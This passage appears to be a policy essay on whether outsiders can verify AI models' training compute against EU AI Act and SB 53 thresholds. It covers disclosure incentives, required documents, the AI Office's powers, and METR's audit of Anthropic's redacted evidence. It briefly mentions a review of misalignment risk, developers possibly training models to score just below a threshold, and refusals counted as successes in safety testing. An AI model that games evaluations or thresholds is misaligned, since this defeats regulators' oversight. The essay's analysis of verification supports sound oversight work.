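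The result changes if publishing has a cost. Suppose outsiders care only about whether a model is above the threshold. If everyone believes a developer's model is above it, that costs the developer $10 million in lost business and extra work. Publishing costs a developer $7 million because rivals learn from the figure. If all five stay silent, outsiders put each one's chance of being above the threshold at 60%. Silence then has an expected cost of $6 million for a developer below it, which is less than the cost of publishing, so it stays silent, and so do the others. Outsiders learn nothing from this, since the chance was 60% to begin with.

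The same costs could also produce the opposite outcome. If developers below the threshold usually published, a silent one would almost certainly be above it. Silence would then cost a developer close to $10 million, so paying $7 million to publish would make sense. What analysts can infer from silence therefore depends partly on custom, and the leading AI developers customarily don't publish compute.

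The argument's other assumptions are also weak. Outsiders can't properly check a compute figure, even for an open model. Publishing a false figure would carry some legal risk, so a published figure is still some evidence. But an honest developer gains less from publishing if readers can't tell its figure from a false one.

Staying silent also seems to do developers little harm, since their duties under the AI Act don't depend on what outsiders believe. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all rank in the middle of the index, and Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a high one. It also isn't clear that a high compute figure would hurt a company, since it may want investors to think its model is large even if it wants regulators to think it is small.

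The argument works better where customers use the information. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, the three highest scorers, all sell mainly to businesses. A company that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask how the developer made the model. Amazon also sells mainly to businesses but scored 39, so customer type explains only part of the difference in scores.

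### Silence about models near the threshold

The 13 companies in the index allow a rough test of what can be inferred about compute from a company's silence. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP includes the main models of five of them: Anthropic's Claude 4, Google's Gemini 2.5, OpenAI's o3, xAI's Grok 3 and, counting its largest version, Meta's Llama 4. None of the five published its compute. A company chosen at random from the 13 has a 38% chance of having its main model on the list, compared with 45% for one chosen from the 11 that published no figure. Knowing that a company published no figure therefore raises the chance by only seven percentage points, although the sample is small and Epoch AI may have missed some models.

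How much a developer withholds is not much more helpful. Wan and colleagues observe that the models thought to have used the most compute come from the most secretive developers. But the five companies with models on the list averaged 9% on compute disclosure, and the other companies that published no total also averaged 9%, excluding DeepSeek, which scored 44%.

An analyst can conclude little from a developer's silence. Midjourney disclosed nothing about its compute, but it makes image models, and Epoch AI has not identified any image model above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. xAI disclosed only that it trained Grok 3 in its own data center, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 used 46 times the threshold.

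The two companies that published are probably below the threshold, as expected under the unravelling argument. IBM reported spending about $2 million on the final pre-training run of its Granite 3 8B model, and Writer reported spending about $6 million on compute. At $2 an hour for a chip like Nvidia's H100, running at 40% utilization, these sums buy about 1.4 × 10^24 and 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP. But this only weakly supports the argument, because both companies also have business customers who want the information.

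A partial statement can be more informative than silence. McCandlish said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP. If all of them had, saying so would have been better news for the company and would have revealed only a little more to its rivals. His choice of "most" is fairly good evidence that at least one model used more, which would make Anthropic a frontier developer under SB 53. It isn't proof, because he may just have been cautious, for example if he was unsure how to count some of the compute.

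## Would compulsory disclosure make outside classification trustworthy?

A law that makes developers publish the missing facts would probably work well for training compute. A reported figure would settle most of the cases that estimates leave open, with doubt remaining mainly about models very close to a threshold. But publishing a figure doesn't prove that it is true. Disclosure would also do little to settle disputed wording or reveal decisions that the regulator doesn't publish.

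### What developers must already disclose

Developers must already record most of what an analyst would want to know, but mainly for regulators. In the EU, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation unless the open-source exemption applies. Annex XI of the AI Act, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute reproduces online, lists the required contents, including the compute used in training, the training time and the number of data points. Providers share this information with the AI Office or national authorities on request, according to Mondaq's *Trade secrets in the AI era*.

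| Document | Who receives it | Must it give training compute? |
|---|---|---|
| EU notification of a systemic-risk model | The Commission | Yes |
| EU technical documentation | The AI Office, on request | Yes |
| EU information for companies that build on a model | Those companies | No, but it must give the number of parameters |
| EU summary of training content | Everyone | No, only a broad range for the amount of data |
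| Model report under the EU Code of Practice | The AI Office, with a public summary in some cases | Not in the public summary |
| SB 53 transparency report | Everyone | No |
| SB 53 summary of risks from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | No |

None of the public documents has to include a compute figure. The AI Act also limits what officials can disclose. Future of Life Institute's *Article 78* sets out the duty of the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and confidential business information.

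Companies that build on a model receive a little more information than the public. Future of Life Institute's *Annex XII* lists the model's architecture and number of parameters, but not its training compute. A company therefore has to estimate the original model's training compute to determine whether its own modification passes the one-third test.

The public summary of training content can help analysts classify some models. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, it should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". For text, the provider ticks one of three boxes: under a billion tokens, between a billion and 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. The middle box covers a ten-thousandfold range, so it is almost useless for estimating compute, but the top box gives a minimum. If a provider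 ticks the top box for an open model that uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, and the model was trained on all the data at least once, training took at least 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the systemic-risk threshold.

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments that providers can sign to show they comply with the Act. Signatories send the AI Office a safety report on each of their systemic-risk models. They publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can leave sensitive commercial information out of it.

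California's SB 53 requires large developers to include more than basic details in their transparency reports. They must also summarize their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A State Assembly committee analysis called the bill's approach "very light-touch" and described transparency as its means of holding developers accountable. Even these longer reports don't have to state how much compute was used to train the model, which is the figure that determines whether the statute applies.

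Adding compute to the required contents might not make it public. The statute, as AGORA reproduces it, lets developers redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer must describe the kind of redaction and justify it as far as those concerns allow, and must keep the unredacted text for five years. A company that regards its compute as a trade secret would probably redact the figure unless the legislature prohibited it.

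### What the AI Office can find out

The AI Office has much more power to obtain information than any outside analyst. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrective measures, as Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. According to Stan, a company can be fined just for refusing a request for information, wherever it has its headquarters. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) describes a regulation, in force since 10 August, that sets out how providers must give access to their models and how the Commission chooses independent experts.

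The AI Office titled its first requests, dated 24 August, "Simple request for information". Providers of systemic-risk models also received questions about the duties that apply only to those models. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, writes that the AI Office now expects providers to have checked whether their models are general-purpose and whether they pose systemic risk.

The AI Office must have had at least a rough idea of which providers belong in the tier to decide who should get the additional questions. It has therefore already done much of the classification that outsiders are attempting, using notifications or its own research. A provider that received the extra questions could say so without revealing anything about its compute.

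The AI Office also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other companies' models. These give outside estimates a practical use, because someone who complains only needs to persuade an official to ask, not prove that a model is over the threshold. The whistleblower tool could be even more valuable, since an employee may know the actual figure.

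However, the person who complained may never learn the answer. Before the Commission can fine a provider, it must let the provider respond to its preliminary findings. The regulation also protects business secrets when the provider looks at the Commission's file. Much of the technical evidence could stay confidential even if the case ended in a fine.

California is less able to check compliance. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the American advocacy group ARI, points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

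Its whistleblower protections may also not cover the people who know most about compute. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) describes the protected employees as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules training runs knows how many chips a run used and for how long, but may have no such responsibility.

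### What a reported figure would settle

Compulsory disclosure would narrow the range in which a model's classification is uncertain. If providers published the estimates they already owe the Commission, which must be accurate to within 30%, a reported figure above about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP would put a model over the European threshold even if the provider had overestimated as much as the rules allow. A figure below about 7.7 × 10^24 would put it under. Only models between those figures would remain uncertain, and the upper figure is less than twice the lower. By comparison, when an outside estimate could be off by a factor of ten, the uncertain range runs from 10^24 to 10^26.

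If the number of models falls with compute at the rate Epoch AI's counts imply, a weak estimate leaves open the classification of roughly 90 models, those between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP. Compulsory figures would leave open only about 10, those between 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so they would resolve roughly nine out of ten of these cases. The real gain would be smaller, because analysts already have better evidence for some of these models.

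A single compute total is still ambiguous if readers don't know what it includes. SB 53, for instance, leaves open whether compute used to generate private training data counts. Publishing separate figures for pre-training, post-training and generating synthetic data would at least let readers apply either interpretation and see that the dispute is about the law.

More detail would also make false figures harder to sustain. If a company published its chip-hours alongside its total, an analyst could work out the utilization that the two imply. Suppose a model took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP on Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed. This would require about 8.3 million chip-hours:

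(1.2 × 10^25) ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 8.3 × 10^6 chip-hours

If a company reported its true chip-hours but claimed only 2 × 10^24 FLOP, the figures would imply utilization of about 7%, which no competent developer would accept. A claim of 8 × 10^24, just under the threshold, would imply 27%, which is low but believable. Such checks catch large understatements, but a company just over a threshold needs only a small one to appear below it.

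They also can't reveal a run that the company never mentions. A report in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses the difficulty of verifying both declared and undeclared training runs. Checking a declared run means comparing a figure with records, but somebody has to discover an undeclared run before anyone can check it.

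### New York's experience with self-classification

New York City has a disclosure law that leaves companies to judge whether it covers them. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, concerns software that scores or ranks job applicants. Employers whose software substantially assists or replaces human judgment must have an independent auditor test it for bias, and must publish a summary of the results.

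Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had student investigators search 391 employers' websites for these documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the software. The other employers may not have used such software, may have used it but decided that their recruiters still made the real decisions, or may have broken the law. The researchers called this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds nothing can't tell which explanation is right.

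An audit by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025 suggests that the city's regulator, its consumer protection department, wasn't finding many violations either. The department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one that had not complied, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. Operators at the city's helpline sent three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the wrong place.

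Hiring software is an imperfect comparison for AI models. A law on hiring software could apply to thousands of employers, and applicants usually can't see what software an employer uses. Leading AI models have far fewer developers, and the products are well known. When the AI Accountability Lab checked for training-content summaries, it found 39 and counted another 20 as missing, a much better disclosure rate than in New York. The lab could call them missing because it was fairly sure that the law required them.

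New York's problem is more likely to recur near the lower thresholds. At 10^23 FLOP there are hundreds of models from many little-known developers, and a company that decides its model isn't general-purpose doesn't have to tell anyone. A disclosure law could fix part of this by requiring every developer that sells access to a language model to state whether it has passed a compute threshold. Failing to answer would then be a violation. The law would have to define the developers it covers by something outsiders can see, such as a model on public sale.

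The experience with complaints also matters for the AI Office, whose complaint tool will be of little use if the people who could complain don't know what the law requires or have too little information to suspect a violation. Published figures would therefore help the regulator as well as outside analysts.

### What happened when outsiders saw Anthropic's evidence

Local Law 144 shows what can go wrong when companies judge their own status. Even when a company does disclose information, the disclosure has limits, as a dispute about Anthropic's risk report shows. In August 2026, Anthropic published an assessment saying that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, read a longer private version.

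According to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also considered it plausible that the overall effect exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

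The public sentence was arguably true, but it left readers with too low an estimate. A figure of 1.97 is only 1.5% below two, a smaller difference than anyone could measure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from the models it covered was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A rule that required companies to report only whether they were above or below a threshold would permit this kind of statement.

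METR could make the correction because Anthropic had given it unusual access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the work, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, including data on training compute. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

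The public can check only part of the result. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Brinsa reports that METR acknowledged readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

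Redactions seem to depend on how much an evaluator sees. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR published their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but removed nothing. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report, so they had less confidential information to reveal. The November assessment went much deeper, and much more of its evidence was redacted.

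Access didn't produce a precise answer either. METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate on a combined benchmark index, but the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 with other reasonable choices in the analysis. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to combine it.

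Compute should be easier to verify than how much AI speeds up research. Estimating the speedup takes judgment, but counting the operations in a training run mostly means adding up records. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence but left METR free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Most people would need only the conclusion of a compute audit. An auditor who had seen the logs could report that a model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and readers could act on that without seeing the logs.

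### Comparing the remedies

Proposals to make company disclosures more reliable address different weaknesses, and each leaves something that outsiders must take on trust.

| Remedy | Weakness it addresses | What outsiders would still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| A standard way to count compute | Companies can count the same run differently | The company's records |
| Penalties for false statements | A company may gain by misreporting | That someone would notice a false figure |
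| Outside audits | The public can't check the records | The auditor |
| Evaluators inside companies | An auditor may see only what the company selects | The evaluator, and the terms of access |
| A public register with reasons | Nobody outside knows what the regulator decided | The regulator |

The European Commission could introduce a standard count without new legislation, because *Article 53* gives it the power to set calculation methods so that providers' compute documentation is "comparable and verifiable". This is probably the easiest remedy, and it would make the others work better, since an auditor can't say that a total is wrong without a rule on what it should include.

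Both places already penalize false statements, but California's penalties don't clearly cover a false compute figure. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, and, for large developers, about how they follow their safety framework. The ban excludes statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time, so an honest, reasonable underestimate of compute wouldn't be penalized.

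The ban also applies only to frontier developers. If a company falsely claimed to have stayed below 10^26 FLOP, the Attorney General would first have to prove the claim false, so the state would have to establish the company's status by other means before it could enforce the ban. The AI Act avoids this problem because its fines also cover incorrect or misleading answers to the Commission's requests for information. That provision protects the regulator but does not cover false statements to the public.

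Outside audits would do more to make a published figure believable, provided that the company can't choose the conclusion. METR's record suggests that review can change what a company publishes. After reviewing Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version along the lines anticipated in METR's updated review. Audits can also cover several companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR stated that, except where the report said otherwise, no redactions had removed anything important to its conclusions.

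These were all voluntary arrangements. Brinsa notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests during METR's assessment. Martino Lena reports that the company didn't give the UK's AI Security Institute early access to its model Mythos 5.1, then committed a few days later to having outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic may have had good reasons for both decisions, but a legal classification shouldn't depend on whether a company chooses to cooperate at the time.

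Evaluators who work inside a company could, in principle, discover a training run it had not declared. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories, and the European AI Office has organized a workshop on embedded evaluations of systemic-risk models. Embedding evaluators would be an expensive way to check a compute total. It makes more sense if they mainly test models and safeguards and check compute as a small part of the job.

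Audits and embedded evaluators establish facts, but some of the hardest questions aren't factual. OpenAI and The Midas Project worked from the same risk rating for GPT-5.3-Codex and still disagreed about what it required. The large ESM3 protein model has a published compute figure, but its status under the AI Act is open to argument. Only someone with the authority to decide can settle cases like these.

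A public register that gives reasons would therefore help outside classification most. The Commission must already keep a list of systemic-risk models, but an entry could be just a name. A more useful entry would record when the provider notified the Commission, whether compute or designation put the model in the tier, and which versions count as the same model, and would explain the reasoning in a few sentences. The register would also need to include models that the Commission considered but decided not to classify as systemic-risk. Otherwise, outside analysts couldn't tell whether the Commission had accepted a provider's rebuttal or the provider had never notified it.

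Such reasons would also help with models that the Commission hadn't yet considered. If it explained why one protein model was or wasn't general-purpose, lawyers could apply the explanation to the next one. Martino Lena proposes a similar requirement for safety testing, under which providers would have to place their judgment calls in a public taxonomy and explain them. In one of her examples, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra and counted the model's refusals as successes, on the assumption that it could have done the task. She considers the choice defensible, but thinks providers should have to present it as a choice.

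### California's clause on outside verification

California's Department of Technology can consider these problems in its yearly recommendations on SB 53's definitions, the first of which are due by 1 January 2027. The Department must weigh the "external verifiability" of coverage, among other factors.

The Department must also consider how simple the definitions are to apply, and whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them. These aims conflict. A compute threshold suits developers, who plan their runs in advance, but is hard for outsiders to apply. Anyone could check a model against a threshold based on public test scores, but the developer couldn't be sure of the score until the model existed. Such a threshold might also tempt developers to train models to score just below it.

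Revenue comes closest to satisfying all three, because a listed company publishes its accounts and knows roughly what it will earn. SB 53 already uses revenue to identify large developers. But a test based only on revenue would cover a rich company with a small model and miss a start-up with a dangerous one.

The best option may be to keep the compute threshold and have developers declare publicly when they pass it. Developers could still plan ahead, and outsiders would have a statement they could rely on or challenge. However, the clause is about definitions and the Department can only make recommendations, so the legislature would have to amend the statute to create a duty to declare.

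### Secrecy, security and cost

Developers object to publishing compute mainly because they consider the figure a trade secret. Latham & Watkins warn that even SB 53's existing requirements force companies to balance transparency against the risk of exposing intellectual property. The concern is valid because compute shows how efficiently a developer trains.

European law doesn't treat trade secrecy as absolute. In *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, Margoni and King (2026) describe trade secrets as limiting disclosure only under certain conditions. They draw on *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*, an automated credit scoring case in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a company claiming a trade secret must show the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), German courts take a similar approach in competition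 cases, where disclosure has to be "suitable, necessary, and appropriate".

That standard favors publishing a model's tier instead of its exact compute, because rivals learn little from the tier. A law could require companies to state only whether a model is below 10^25 FLOP, between 10^25 and 10^26, or above 10^26, while the regulator or an auditor held the exact figure. But outsiders would lose the consistency checks that detailed figures make possible, so an auditor is needed more when companies publish tiers than when they publish exact figures.

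Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes a similar view of METR's assessment. He would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all, and he wants Congress to subpoena the full version. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary.

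Security is a weaker reason to withhold a compute total. Knowing that a released model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train doesn't help anyone attack or steal it. The concern is stronger for unreleased models, whose existence might interest spies, and for detailed descriptions of data centers. A law could meet most of this concern by requiring publication only on release. Outsiders would then learn nothing about models that companies use only internally, so the regulator would need to receive those figures in confidence.

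Calculating compute should cost little, because European providers already have to document the figure. Audits are more expensive. METR's work at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks, roughly half a year of one person's time. Auditing ten companies a year at the same depth would take between five and six full-time people. That is a trivial expense for companies that spend billions on chips, and an audit of compute alone should take much less time.

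The burden would be harder to justify for small developers training models near 10^23 FLOP. Training a model of that size can cost well under $1 million, and an audit could add noticeably to that. Regulators could instead ask these companies for a signed declaration and audit a random sample. They could also reserve full audits for models whose reported compute is close to a threshold or far from outside analysts' estimates.
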